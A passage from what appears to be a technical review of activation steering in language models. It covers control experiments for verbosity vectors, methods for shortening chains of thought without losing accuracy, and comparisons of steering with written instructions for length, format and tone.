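### Zero and reversed coefficients

With a coefficient of zero, the steering code runs but adds nothing. If the seed, hardware and batch size are the same, the output should match ordinary generation token for token, and any difference points to a software error. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, used a zero-coefficient run from their steering program as the baseline for every comparison. This makes the comparisons fair but can't reveal an error that affects all the runs equally. In one of their tests, the program added an instruction that some prompts already contained, so it appeared twice. Comparing the zero run with ordinary generation could have caught this. In a length experiment, repeating "Answer briefly" might change the result considerably.

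One can check whether steering is merely damaging the model by subtracting the vector as well as adding it. Subtracting a verbosity vector should shorten answers, so if both lengthen them, the model is probably just breaking down. Jung and colleagues saw this kind of failure in a pilot experiment with Gemma-4-31B, where steering in either direction at high strengths lowered the share of events about relationships, and much of the text degenerated.

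Walsh and Barkett tried to change how much Gemma 3 4B would bet in a casino or investment scenario, on a scale from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. The average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs when they added the vector and by 12 when they subtracted it, but the median change was always zero. A length experiment would look similar if a few answers reached the maximum length whether the vector was added or subtracted, while the rest stayed the same length.

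For length, the two directions can be combined into two numbers. If r₊ is the length ratio with the vector added and r₋ is the ratio with it subtracted, then

directional effect = √(r₊ / r₋)

common effect = √(r₊ × r₋)

If adding the vector doubles length and subtracting it halves length, the directional effect is a factor of 2 and the common effect is a factor of 1 (no change). If adding and subtracting the vector both double length, the directional effect is 1 and the common effect is 2, which is a sign of damage.

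If adding a vector lengthens answers and subtracting it shortens them, that is only weak evidence that it is a verbosity vector. For small coefficients, steering has a roughly linear effect, so almost any vector, including a random one, will lengthen answers slightly in one direction and shorten them in the other. The effect of the verbosity vector must therefore be clearly larger than the effects of random vectors.

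Reversing the prompts is also useful. Luo and colleagues tested their anti-sycophancy vectors on 64 facts, each stated once by a user who had it wrong and once by a user who had it right. With both models and both scoring methods, the vector favoured correcting the user who was wrong. In three of these four cases, it also lowered the score for the right response to the user who was correct, so it may have made the model contrary rather than truthful.

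The equivalent test for length applies the vector to requests for brief answers and to requests for detailed ones. A verbosity vector should lengthen the answers to both. If the brief answers get longer and the detailed ones get shorter, the vector is weakening the model's response to instructions.

### Prompts not used to choose the setting

The setting that scores best out of many tends to look better than it is, but in Raj's experiment the effect barely shrank, averaging 12.5 percentage points on the questions used to choose the setting and 12.4 on new ones.

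The limits on side effects carried over to new data less reliably than the intended effect did. Raj had also chosen coefficients to keep the accuracy loss on three general tests within a limit. With a limit of 1 percentage point, 23 of 24 settings still had the intended effect on new questions, but only 9 of the 24 also stayed within the limit on new test items. The rule used the pessimistic end of a confidence interval, so some of these failures may be noise. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 settings passed both checks. For a verbosity vector, the termination-failure rate and content fidelity therefore need rechecking on new prompts as much as length does.

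New prompts of the same kind as those used to build the vector are also an easy test. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions in one subject area and tested them in another. Among cases where the vector had worked in its own area, the median vector kept less than half of its effect. A vector built from maths solutions should likewise be tested on open-ended requests before anyone calls it a general verbosity vector.

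### Vectors for other traits also change length

When Xu added the analogy vector to Gemma-2-9B on creative-writing prompts, the average answer grew 16 per cent, from 49 tokens to 57. That is more than half the increase that the vectors built for length produced before answers began to break down. Xu found that random vectors of the same norm left the quality scores unchanged, but doesn't report their effect on length.

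The compassion vector that Herbster and colleagues added to Llama-3.3-70B nearly tripled the length of answers. At coefficients of 4 and 5, the average was just below the generation cap of 1,024 tokens, so nearly every answer must have reached the cap or come close. The extra length seems to come from steering every token strongly, not from compassion itself. Two gentler methods, which steer only the tokens that seem to lack compassion, raised the compassion score almost as much without making answers longer than normal. Strong steering doesn't always lengthen answers, since an honesty vector in the same model left length stable.

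Raj collected 288 sets of free-form answers, each with one unsteered and two steered versions, and excluded 12 sets because an answer in each didn't finish within 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1 8B, seven while steering away from refusal and five while steering towards hallucination. Excluding them makes sense when measuring how often a model refuses, but in a length experiment the unfinished answers would be part of the result.

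Vectors for other traits make a good additional control. Unlike random vectors, they come from real differences between texts, and later layers are likely to respond to them about as strongly as to a verbosity vector. If a compassion vector lengthens answers as much as the verbosity vector does at the same divergence, we have little reason to think the verbosity vector captures anything specific to length.

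### What the layer-24 result establishes

Merzouk and colleagues ran some of these controls when they steered Llama-3.1-8B along the direction of their probe for remaining length. They included a coefficient of zero and tried both signs of the vector. The table applies the two formulas above to the length ratios they report.

| Layer and coefficient | Ratio when added | Ratio when subtracted | Directional effect | Common effect |
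|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, 4 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| Layer 24, 4 | 1.05 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| Layer 24, 8 | 1.21 | 0.65 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

The vector fails the test at layer 8, because answers get shorter whether it is added or subtracted, and this common effect is larger than the directional one. It passes at layer 24. With a coefficient of 8, the directional effect there is a factor of 1.36, on top of a common shortening of 11 per cent. Layer 16 can't be judged this way, because most answers there reach the cap at a coefficient of +4.

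Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that their study had no random-direction control, so it offers nothing to compare the 1.36 with. That figure would be impressive if random vectors at layer 24 typically had a directional effect of 1.05, but it would mean little if they reached 1.3. Testing twenty random vectors, each added and subtracted on 200 of the same maths problems, would require about 2 million tokens of output, which is a small job for a model of this size.

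The study's control probes were trained on shuffled counts, and steering with their weights would test the extraction procedure. The most useful control is the probe that never learned how far along an answer was. If its weights changed length as much as the original probe's, the original vector's effect couldn't be due to information about progress through the answer.

Choosing the best setting after seeing the results can produce an apparent effect by chance, but only a small one. With 1,319 problems per setting and the noise assumed earlier, picking the best of 18 settings that have no real effect would produce an apparent effect of only about 1 per cent. The choice of layer is a bigger concern. The vector gave orderly results at one of three layers, so a fair comparison should try each random vector at all three layers and use its best result.

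The experiment shows that adding this vector at layer 24 causes a change in length, because nothing else differs between the runs. From −8 to +8, the change is orderly and goes as expected on both sides of zero, and few answers reach the length cap. The result covers one model and one kind of maths problem. The experiment doesn't show that the vector's direction matters more than its size, that the vector changes anything besides when the model stops, or that the answers are still correct.

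### A minimal protocol

The steps below are roughly in order of increasing effort. It helps to first confirm that a real effect can pass the tests. Luo and colleagues did so with vectors that make a model continue an English text in French. These vectors outperformed all three of their control families in two models. For length, a written instruction such as "Answer in one sentence" can show that the prompts and the length measure can detect a real change.

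| Step | Result that counts against the vector |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose the layer, coefficients, length measure and failure limit on development prompts, then freeze them. | No setting changes length without exceeding the failure limit. |
| 2. Compare a zero-coefficient run with ordinary generation, using the same seed and hardware. | The outputs differ. The code needs fixing before any result can count. |
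| 3. Add and subtract the vector on new prompts, including requests for brief and for detailed answers. | The effect vanishes, both directions change length the same way, or brief answers grow while detailed ones shrink. |
| 4. Repeat with at least 20 random vectors of the same norm, giving them the same choice of layers. | Any of them has as large a directional effect. |
| 5. Rescale the random vectors to the same divergence, leaving out the end-of-text token, and repeat. | Any of them has as large a directional effect. |
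| 6. Rebuild the vector with half of the contrast pairs swapped, at least 20 times. | A rebuilt vector nearly at right angles to the original changes length as much. |
| 7. Add vectors for several other traits at the same divergence. | They change length as much. |
| 8. Add a constant to the end-of-text score that gives the same mean length. | The steered answers keep no more content, or add no more, than the ones this produces. |

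A vector that fails only at step 8 still changes length reliably, but adding a constant to one token's score does the same thing more simply.

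## Can steering shorten a chain of thought without losing accuracy?

A chain of thought is a means to an answer, so accuracy directly tests whether steering removed anything the model needed. Reasoning models also have a lot to cut, because they often keep checking an answer after they find it. In an example from Azizi and colleagues, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, was asked for the greater of two consecutive even integers whose product is 288. It found the answer, 18, then verified it by multiplying, factoring and estimating a square root, using 1,761 tokens in total.

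Steering can still make reasoning worse without lowering measured accuracy. Answers that hit the generation cap normally count as wrong, so a vector that shortens reasoning lets more answers finish. The correct answers gained this way can offset those lost when the model skips a check that would have caught a mistake.

### Activation-Steered Compression

Azizi and colleagues call their method Activation-Steered Compression. The 2025 version takes the difference in mean activations between 50 concise and 50 verbose chains of thought, and adds it at every token the model generates. They compared it with several other methods, including SEAL and DEER. SEAL also adds a steering vector, built by contrasting paragraphs that carry out a reasoning step with ones that reflect or change approach. DEER doesn't change the activations. When the model writes "Wait", DEER prompts it for a trial answer,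 and ends the reasoning if the model's confidence in that answer is high enough. The table shows the average number of tokens, with accuracy in brackets.

| Model and test | Unsteered | SEAL | DEER | Activation-Steered Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 3,984 (88.8%) | 2,661 (89.4%) | 2,143 (89.8%) | 1,543 (89.0%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 1,080 (88.6%) | 811 (88.4%) | 917 (90.6%) | 536 (88.6%) |
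| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 3,554 (89.2%) | – | 2,830 (89.2%) | 2,353 (89.2%) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 2,610 (89.1%) | – | 2,124 (89.3%) | 850 (89.3%) |
| QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | 4,508 (93.8%) | – | 3,316 (94.6%) | 2,222 (94.2%) |
| QwQ-32B, GSM8K | 1,530 (96.5%) | – | 977 (96.3%) | 830 (96.4%) |

Activation-Steered Compression cut the reasoning by 34 to 67 per cent, compared with the 12 to 30 per cent that Bhandari and Wade reached before their models' output collapsed. Accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points, which is two answers on the 500 problems of MATH-500. If steering changed one answer in ten from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the difference in accuracy would have a standard error of 1.4 points, so no single MATH-500 result rules out a loss of 2 points. But a loss that large in all six comparisons is unlikely, because the changes in accuracy average slightly above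 zero.

Azizi and colleagues took the questions for their pairs from the same benchmarks they tested on, which could have improved their results. But with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a vector built from GSM8K gave 1,631 tokens and 88.8 per cent accuracy on MATH-500, almost as good as a vector built from MATH-500 itself. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.92. Scherbakov and colleagues needed about 128 stories on each side to get vectors that similar, so 50 pairs seem to be enough to estimate this direction fairly well. Part of the similarity may come from features common to GPT-4o's concise texts in both sets, such as equations under headings.

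The 8-billion-parameter model reportedly ran 2.73 times as fast on MATH-500, but its token count fell only by a factor of 1.5, so shorter text probably accounts for only part of the speed-up.

The choice of coefficient is a weak point. In a sweep on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, larger coefficients saved tokens with little effect on accuracy up to a point, after which accuracy began to drop. The coefficient that Azizi and colleagues calculated from their limit on divergence was close to that point. But in *Steer2Edit* (2026), which used Qwen3-4B-Thinking and concise texts written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the calculated coefficient was too small to noticeably change length or accuracy.

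One possible reason is that the formula depends on the combined size of the changes in all token scores, including those of tokens the model would never choose. Suppose each unit of coefficient changes the scores of 100,000 very improbable tokens by 0.01. The combined size of these changes is √100,000 × 0.01, or about 3.2, so the formula limits the coefficient to 0.02, even though the model's probabilities barely change.

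The 2026 version instead applies the limit while an optimiser searches for the vector. Azizi and colleagues tested it on five benchmarks, including one for writing code, and on models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. It cut token use by up to 69.4 per cent while maintaining accuracy. The simple difference in means had already cut it by up to 67.4 per cent, so any large benefit from the optimiser must be in the less favourable cases.

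### A vector added only at paragraph breaks

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, targeted the self-checks in a chain of thought. Vitenko trained a natural language autoencoder on Qwen3-1.7B. This is a pair of models, one that describes an activation in words and one that turns a description back into an activation. Vitenko then took one correct solution to a competition problem, in which 35 of the paragraph breaks are followed by a word or phrase of doubt such as "Wait" or "But".

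The first model described the activation at each break, and each description ended with a prediction of the text to come. Vitenko replaced that prediction with a fixed passage saying that the derivation continues. The second model turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and Vitenko subtracted the original's activation from the edited one's. To get the steering vector, Vitenko scaled each of the 35 differences to a norm of 1, averaged them, and scaled the average to a norm of 1.

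The autoencoder may not be essential, because Vitenko didn't try hand-written descriptions in place of the generated ones. The wording of the fixed passage affected the vector more than the source of the activations did. Five paraphrases of it gave vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.75, compared with 0.93 or more for vectors from different solutions.

During reasoning, the program adds the vector only at paragraph breaks, starting at token 256. At full strength, the vector has the same norm as the residual stream, but it is added at only about 3 to 5 per cent of tokens. Attention carries little of the change forward to later tokens. Vitenko ran 789 steered answers through the model again, with and without the vector, and compared the probability of every token. Excluding tokens right after a steered break, 99.1 per cent of the probabilities differed by less than a fifth.

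The savings shrink and the losses grow as the problems get harder.

| Test | Unsteered accuracy | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1,319 problems | 90.3% | 45.8% | −0.82 |
| MATH-500 | 91.15% | 31.3% | −3.05 |
| 128 competition problems | 50.0% | 14.1% | −7.0 |

The same pattern appears within MATH-500, which has five levels of difficulty. Accuracy didn't change at level 1, but it fell by 2.0 points at level 4 and 8.2 points at level 5. These losses are larger than any in the 2025 comparison by Azizi and colleagues, but Vitenko's model is also smaller, with 1.7 billion weights compared to their 7 to 32 billion.

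To check whether the steered reasoning was still readable, Vitenko had a judge model examine 200 pairs of correct MATH-500 solutions. It accepted 85 per cent of the unsteered solutions and 83.5 per cent of the steered ones as worked examples for a student. On level 5 problems, it accepted 75 per cent of the unsteered solutions and 67.5 per cent of the steered ones, a difference of three solutions out of 40.

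### Controls and competing methods

Three random vectors with the same norm, added at the same places, didn't shorten the reasoning. On MATH-500, all three lengthened the output by 5 to 8 per cent with no loss of accuracy, so the effects of random vectors on length don't always cancel out. A comparison with only three random vectors can't give a p-value below 0.25, but a 31 per cent reduction is far outside their range.

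Reversing the vector makes the model write more. On 400 development questions, with the added vector at a quarter of the residual stream's norm, Vitenko's vector reduced length by 24 per cent and its reverse increased it by 35 per cent. The formulas from the previous section give a directional effect of 1.33 and a common effect of 1.01, so almost all of the change depends on the vector's direction. At full strength, the reversed vector more than tripled the length, and 55 per cent of answers reached the cap.

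Vitenko also built a vector from 297 correct solutions by subtracting the mean activation before "Wait" paragraphs from the mean before ordinary ones. After tuning, this vector cut tokens on MATH-500 by 20.1 per cent and accuracy by 1.45 points, both smaller drops than with the autoencoder's vector. It lost about 0.07 points of accuracy for each per cent of tokens saved, compared with 0.10 for the autoencoder's vector. The results therefore don't show that the autoencoder's vector loses less accuracy for the same saving in tokens.

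The next table compares VERS with other methods on another 400 problems from the MATH test set. A "doubt paragraph" is one whose first sentence contains an English word or phrase expressing doubt. DEER's token count includes its trial answers. The word bans stop the model from choosing tokens such as "Wait", either only at the start of a paragraph or anywhere.

| Method | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy (points) | Doubt paragraphs removed |
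|---|---|---|---|
| VERS, full strength | 32.2% | −3.12 | 89.9% |
| VERS, half strength | 29.8% | −1.62 | 83.0% |
| SEAL, tuned | 18.6% | −1.75 | 82.5% |
| DEER | 37.6% | −2.94 | 47.3% |
| Word ban at paragraph starts | 24.8% | −2.62 | 88.5% |
| Word ban everywhere | 30.5% | −5.06 | 99.1% |

Halving the strength of VERS recovers about half of the lost accuracy and reduces the token savings only slightly. At half strength, VERS saves 11 percentage points more tokens than SEAL at about the same accuracy. DEER saves more tokens than VERS at full strength, also at about the same accuracy.

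Azizi and colleagues found that their method, Activation-Steered Compression, saved more tokens than DEER, while Vitenko found that DEER saved more than VERS. Activation-Steered Compression may therefore be a stronger steering method than VERS, but the comparison is indirect and the studies used different models. DEER lowered accuracy by 3 points in Vitenko's test and by at most 0.2 points in Azizi and colleagues', so the choice of model and test seems to matter as much as the method.

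### Larger models

To move the vector to larger models, Vitenko ran the same texts through a small and a large model, then fitted a linear map from the small model's activations to the large one's. The map converts the vector for use in the large model, and only its strength needs tuning again. All four models in the table belong to the Qwen3 family, and the largest has 235 billion weights. The smallest model's results on the MATH problems differ slightly from those above because they come from a separate run.

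| Weights | MATH: tokens saved | MATH: change in accuracy | Competition: tokens saved | Competition: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 30.2% | −2.1 | 14.1% | −7.0 |
| 8 billion | 31.9% | −0.1 | 11.1% | −3.2 |
| 30 billion | 30.2% | −0.6 | 11.6% | −5.4 |
| 235 billion | 35.1% | −0.8 | 22.5% | −5.6 |

Random vectors passed through the same maps made the larger models' output 4 to 7 per cent longer, so the maps don't cause the saving. The small losses on the MATH problems are weak evidence that larger models can do without their checks, because those models solve 98 to 99 per cent of the problems without steering. Every model lost at least 3 points of accuracy on competition problems, which are harder.

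A model can also learn to write shorter answers without the vector. Vitenko fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model on its own shortest correct steered answers. It then wrote 33 per cent fewer tokens on new MATH problems without steering, and its accuracy fell by 0.85 points. Fine-tuning on its shortest correct unsteered answers reduced the token count by only 0.2 per cent.

### Why counting "Wait" is misleading

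Counting words like "Wait" can miss some of a model's checking, because a model can check its work without them. On a problem about the area of an ellipse, the unsteered Qwen3-1.7B wrote 3,682 tokens with 13 doubt paragraphs. The word ban at paragraph starts and VERS at half strength each reduced the number of doubt paragraphs to zero. Under the ban, though, the model went on checking in Chinese and used 3,147 tokens. With VERS, it used 2,603 tokens and still did one geometric check, without introducing it with a word of doubt.

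The comparison of methods also shows, on a larger scale, that removing more doubt paragraphs does not always save more tokens. DEER removed the fewest doubt paragraphs but saved the most tokens. In a separate test on 150 questions, the autoencoder's vector and the difference in means each removed about 90 per cent of doubt paragraphs, but the first shortened the median reasoning by 55 per cent and the second by 27 per cent.

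Language switching is common when steering is strong and the problems are hard. With VERS at full strength, Qwen3-1.7B switched into Chinese in 37 per cent of its attempts at competition problems. Counting the model's checks with a list of English words would miss any written in Chinese, and the switching makes token counts harder to compare. A study of reasoning length should therefore report how often the language changes, and use a measure of checking that doesn't depend on particular words.

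### When the extra text is a loop

Some long chains of thought consist mostly of repetition, and removing that can raise accuracy. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve the maths performance of Qwen3.5-0.8B by editing its weights directly. GPT-6 Astra found that the model tended to get stuck in loops as it reasoned, and changed 0.016 per cent of its weights to prevent them. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, gives the results:

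| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that reached the cap of 32,768 tokens | 93.0% | 33.1% |
| MATH-500 accuracy | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| Score on an instruction-following test | 21.0% | 62.3% |

The edit works much like steering. Barry explains that the residual stream shifts in a consistent direction when the model is looping, and that the edit makes two layers add a vector in the opposite direction. He also reports that a steering vector has the same effect.

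Scoring only the finished answers would misrepresent the edit's effect. Before the edit, about 7 per cent of answers finished and about 8 per cent were correct, so nearly all the finished ones must have been right. Afterwards, 67 per cent finished and 48 per cent were correct, so accuracy among the finished answers was roughly 72 per cent. The edit would therefore appear to reduce accuracy, even though the model solved six times as many problems.

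The gain depends on how often the model loops. GPT-6 Astra couldn't meaningfully improve the maths of Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. Loops also occur outside reasoning. *Can Editing 1 Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 95 per cent of Gemma 4's answers to prompts for long factual lists contain loops, and that editing a single neuron can fix them.

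### Which checks matter

Unlike a loop, which adds nothing, a check may correct an error. To find out how often this happens, Vitenko took 1,000 unsteered responses by Qwen3-1.7B to fairly hard MATH problems and forced the model to give its current answer before and after each of 43,539 checks. Only 1.8 per cent of checks turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 1.2 per cent did the reverse. The answer stayed right in 41.4 per cent of cases and stayed wrong in 55.6 per cent.

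A single check therefore almost never matters, but together they do. Corrections outnumbered new mistakes by 249, or about one for every four answers.

Stopping as soon as the model seems to have settled on an answer therefore lowers accuracy. On 387 development questions, Vitenko let the model reason until it had given the same answer at four paragraph breaks in a row. Returning that answer immediately gave 39.5 per cent accuracy. When the model kept reasoning as usual, it used another 2,388 tokens and reached 53.2 per cent. With VERS, it used another 588 tokens and reached 53.0 per cent, though the 95 per cent interval for the difference from usual reasoning runs from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 2.7.

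A check is useful if the current answer is wrong and the check leads to the right one. Useful and useless checks can both begin with "Wait", so the opening words aren't enough to tell them apart. The model also tends to start checking once it has an answer, whether or not that answer is right.

This helps explain why a fixed direction hasn't separated useless checks from useful ones. Vitenko built one vector from the breaks before useless checks and another from the breaks before useful ones, and their cosine similarity was at least 0.98. Both mostly capture that a check is about to begin. A vector built only from useless checks saved as many tokens as the original and lowered accuracy about as much. Any fixed vector also gives the same push at every break, even where the model is about to find a mistake.

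The activations contain some information about which checks will help. A probe that read them at each paragraph break gave a higher score to a break before a useful check than to another break 84 per cent of the time. Vitenko used this probe as a gate that switched steering off for four breaks whenever the score was high. The gate saved 20.1 per cent of tokens, while switching steering off at random for about the same share of breaks saved 29.5 per cent. Accuracy was 1 point lower with the gate, a difference that could be due to chance.

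The gate failed because useful checks are rare, following only about 0.5 per cent of paragraph breaks. In unsteered answers, the gate fired at 10 per cent of breaks and caught 37 per cent of the useful checks. At those rates, only about 2 in every 100 firings are correct, and each incorrect one gives the model four breaks in which to start useless checks. To be correct half the time while still catching 37 per cent of useful checks, a gate could fire at no more than about 0.4 per cent of breaks.

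## Is steering better than asking for a shorter or longer answer?

If you can use only one, asking is usually better than steering. A written instruction works on any model, can set an exact limit and needs no tuning. Steering is more useful when added to an instruction that the model follows only some of the time. Most of the evidence for this comes from properties other than length, such as format and tone.

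### Sentence limits

Stolfo and colleagues asked Phi-3 Mini to answer 200 requests in at most one, two, three, four or five sentences. They then ran the same prompts with their conciseness vector added at a coefficient of 20. The share of answers within the limit rose for all five limits.

Steering can therefore improve on an instruction, but a maximum length is easy to meet with a vector that shortens everything. The vector carries no information about the limit, and Stolfo and colleagues used the same coefficient whether the limit was one sentence or five. A program that deletes everything after the last permitted sentence would achieve full compliance without steering. Asking for two sentences when three are allowed might also help. They tested neither alternative.

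An exact target is harder to hit, because an answer can also be too short. This test used a separate vector for each number of sentences, built from instructions such as "Answer using 4 sentences", and kept the instruction in the prompt. Steering significantly raised the share of answers with exactly the right number of sentences for four of the five targets. When the target was four sentences, steering made the distribution of lengths peak more sharply at four, so the vector didn't simply shorten every answer as much as possible.

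Both experiments compare an instruction alone with an instruction plus steering, so neither tests steering alone against the instruction. Steering may also be less necessary for larger models, since Llama-3.1-70B almost always met the exact word targets that Dunefsky and colleagues set.

### Format instructions

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured all four combinations for format. They retested the format vectors of Stolfo and colleagues, which make a model do things such as write in lower case or produce a bulleted list. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the format, with a judge's coherence score out of 100 in brackets.

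| Model | Neither | Steering only | Instruction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 (92.4) | 29.0 (86.5) | 72.5 (84.6) | 81.7 (79.3) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.6 (94.3) | 39.1 (88.8) | 66.8 (88.6) | 79.0 (84.0) |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8 (90.5) | 19.8 (89.8) | 61.8 (81.5) | 62.5 (80.6) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.4 (96.6) | 30.8 (96.1) | 85.7 (94.8) | 88.7 (94.6) |

The instruction alone worked far better than steering alone in every model. Using both worked best, but the two models whose compliance improved the most with added steering, Phi-3 Mini and Gemma 2 2B, also lost the most coherence. The instruction also lowered coherence, at least as much as steering did, so some of the loss probably comes from the formats themselves.

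Steering is at a disadvantage partly because some instructions contain a number or a phrase, such as "Include two sections". A single vector for "sections" can't specify how many. "Answer in 40 words" has the same problem. A conciseness vector can shorten an answer, but someone has to find the coefficient that gives about 40 words, and that coefficient may give 25 words on one prompt and 70 on another.

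A better steering method closes much of the gap. Heyman and Vandeputte trained a small function that uses the activations at each token to set the steering strength. At a single layer, it reached 55 to 66 per cent compliance without an instruction and 83 to 93 per cent with one. These results are therefore evidence against simple vectors more than against steering in general, though the trained method loses some of the simplicity that makes steering attractive.

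### Tone, topic and readability

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) compares steering with prompting as ways to control the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of news summaries. It doesn't test control of length, since every prompt asked for three sentences and generation was capped at 150 tokens. The next table gives average scores for Llama-3.2-1B on 500 articles. Sentiment runs from −1 to 1, and readability is a US school grade, so a lower score means simpler text.

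| Property | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for more | Steering, coefficient 1 | Steering, coefficient 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Readability | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |

Braun and colleagues conclude that prompting gives weaker control than steering but preserves text quality better. In the table, prompting had a weaker effect only when the steering coefficient was 2. At 1, the two methods had about the same effect. Steering substantially reduced text quality at coefficients beyond 2, or beyond 1 for toxicity, while the prompts barely affected it. Comparing a single prompt wording with a range of coefficients favours steering, because a prompt can also be made stronger, for instance by asking for a "glowing" summary instead of a positive one.

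Of these properties, readability is the closest to verbosity, since both concern how the text explains something. It is also the property on which steering did least well compared with prompting. Steering and prompting made summaries simpler by about the same amount, but prompting was better at making them more complex.

Combining prompting and steering at moderate strengths gave the best balance of control and quality. With an encouraging or discouraging prompt, a coefficient of 0.5 in the matching direction moved sentiment to about 0.5 or −0.5. Steering alone required a coefficient of about 1.5 for a similar shift. If length behaves the same way, adding "Be brief" to the prompt would allow a much smaller coefficient, further from the point where answers collapse.

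Steering may help more when the request goes against the model's usual output. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested four models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights. Prompting worked well when they asked for a maths answer in a box, which models tend to produce anyway. Steering gave stronger control when they asked for the answer in plain text. A model trained to write long answers might similarly follow "Be brief" poorly and respond better to a vector, but they did not test this.

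### Why an instruction isn't just another vector

An instruction also works by changing activations, because later tokens read it through attention. The output of an attention head is a weighted average,

output = Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ

where vⱼ is what the head reads from token j and aⱼ is the weight it gives that token. Suppose the last token of a request has weight 1 and value 2, and the added word "briefly" has weight 3 and value 6. Together they add 1 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 20 to the top sum and 4 to the bottom one. Without the added word, changing the last token's weight to 4 and its value to 5 would add exactly the same amounts.

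Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain assumptions, a steering vector can make such a change for one attention head. But the attention weights depend on the token being processed, so a vector that matches the instruction's effect at one point in the answer may not match it at the next. In OLMo 3 7B, the mismatch tended to grow as the instruction got longer.

When Heyman and Vandeputte compared a model's activations on the same answer with and without an instruction, the difference was large at some tokens and almost zero at others. Steering with a constant vector changes the activations by the same amount at every token, including those where the instruction would have changed almost nothing. This may be why steering does more damage than an instruction for the same effect.

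One remedy is to stop steering early. Zhu and Zhu added vectors only at the last prompt token, or at that token and the next four. This often kept much of the control that full steering gives and preserved more accuracy on general tests. It still affected how the model formatted its final answer after a stretch of reasoning. Steering length this briefly would be a useful test of the planning account, because it can't directly lower the end-of-text score 300 tokens later.

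### How often steering backfires

Steering can work on average and still have the opposite of the intended effect on many prompts. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each set about a different behaviour. The vectors worked on average, but they made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent, depending on the behaviour.

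You need several answers to each prompt to find the prompts on which a brevity vector tends to make answers longer, because sampled lengths vary by chance, unlike the scores in the multiple-choice test. Suppose a vector shortens the typical answer to every prompt by exactly 20 per cent, and the logarithm of length has a standard deviation of 0.2 between samples, as assumed earlier. With one steered and one unsteered answer per prompt, the steered answer would still be longer on about 21 per cent of prompts.

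Reliability also varies with the kind of behaviour. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared steering and prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how strongly it showed the target behaviour.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
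| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak argue that steering can change how a model speaks but can't supply the facts needed to imitate a particular person. Verbosity is mostly a matter of how a model speaks, which suggests that steering can change it. But a detailed answer also needs facts, so if they are right, a vector might lengthen an answer more easily than it adds useful detail. Among the style cues they tested, steering worked well for double spacing but often did worse than an instruction for capital letters.

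Steered answers were also much less relevant, averaging 44.0 out of 100, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. These averages seem to include coefficients up to 20, many of them well above the best setting, so they probably overstate how much a tuned vector reduces relevance.

### Can you tell in advance whether a vector will work?

It would save effort to know from the contrast pairs alone whether a vector is worth testing. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found two measures that predict this across the same 36 behaviours. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference in activations and the steering vector. The other is how well the two sides of the pairs separate along the vector:

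d' = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √[(variance₊ + variance₋) / 2]

Here the means and variances are calculated from the positive and negative activations after projection onto the steering direction. Behaviours with higher agreement or a higher d' had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

Bas and Novak seem to have found the opposite. Across their 50 behaviours, the separation between positive and negative examples correlated at −0.045 with steering success. With 50 data points, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, which is consistent with a weak relationship but not a strong one.

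The two results may not conflict, because the measures differ. Bas and Novak describe theirs as a difference in average activations, which ignores the spread. Suppose one behaviour has a gap of 4 and a standard deviation of 4 on each side, so d' is 1 and the two sides overlap heavily. Another has a gap of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so d' is 4 and the sides hardly overlap. Ranking these behaviours by raw gap gives the opposite order to ranking them by d'. Elsewhere, Bas and Novak describe their measure as a difference in trait scores, which isn't a property of the activations. They also judged written answers, while Braun measured changes in the scores of multiple-choice options.

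Directional agreement and d' take little compute to calculate and are worth reporting for a verbosity vector, but no one has shown that they predict changes in length. High agreement also makes a vector more likely to fail the shuffled-label test.

Changing the prompts used to build the vector may not help much. Braun compared seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples and filled-in answers. The resulting vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but no type was consistently better. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one type were usually hard to steer with the others.

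### Short, friendly and formal at once

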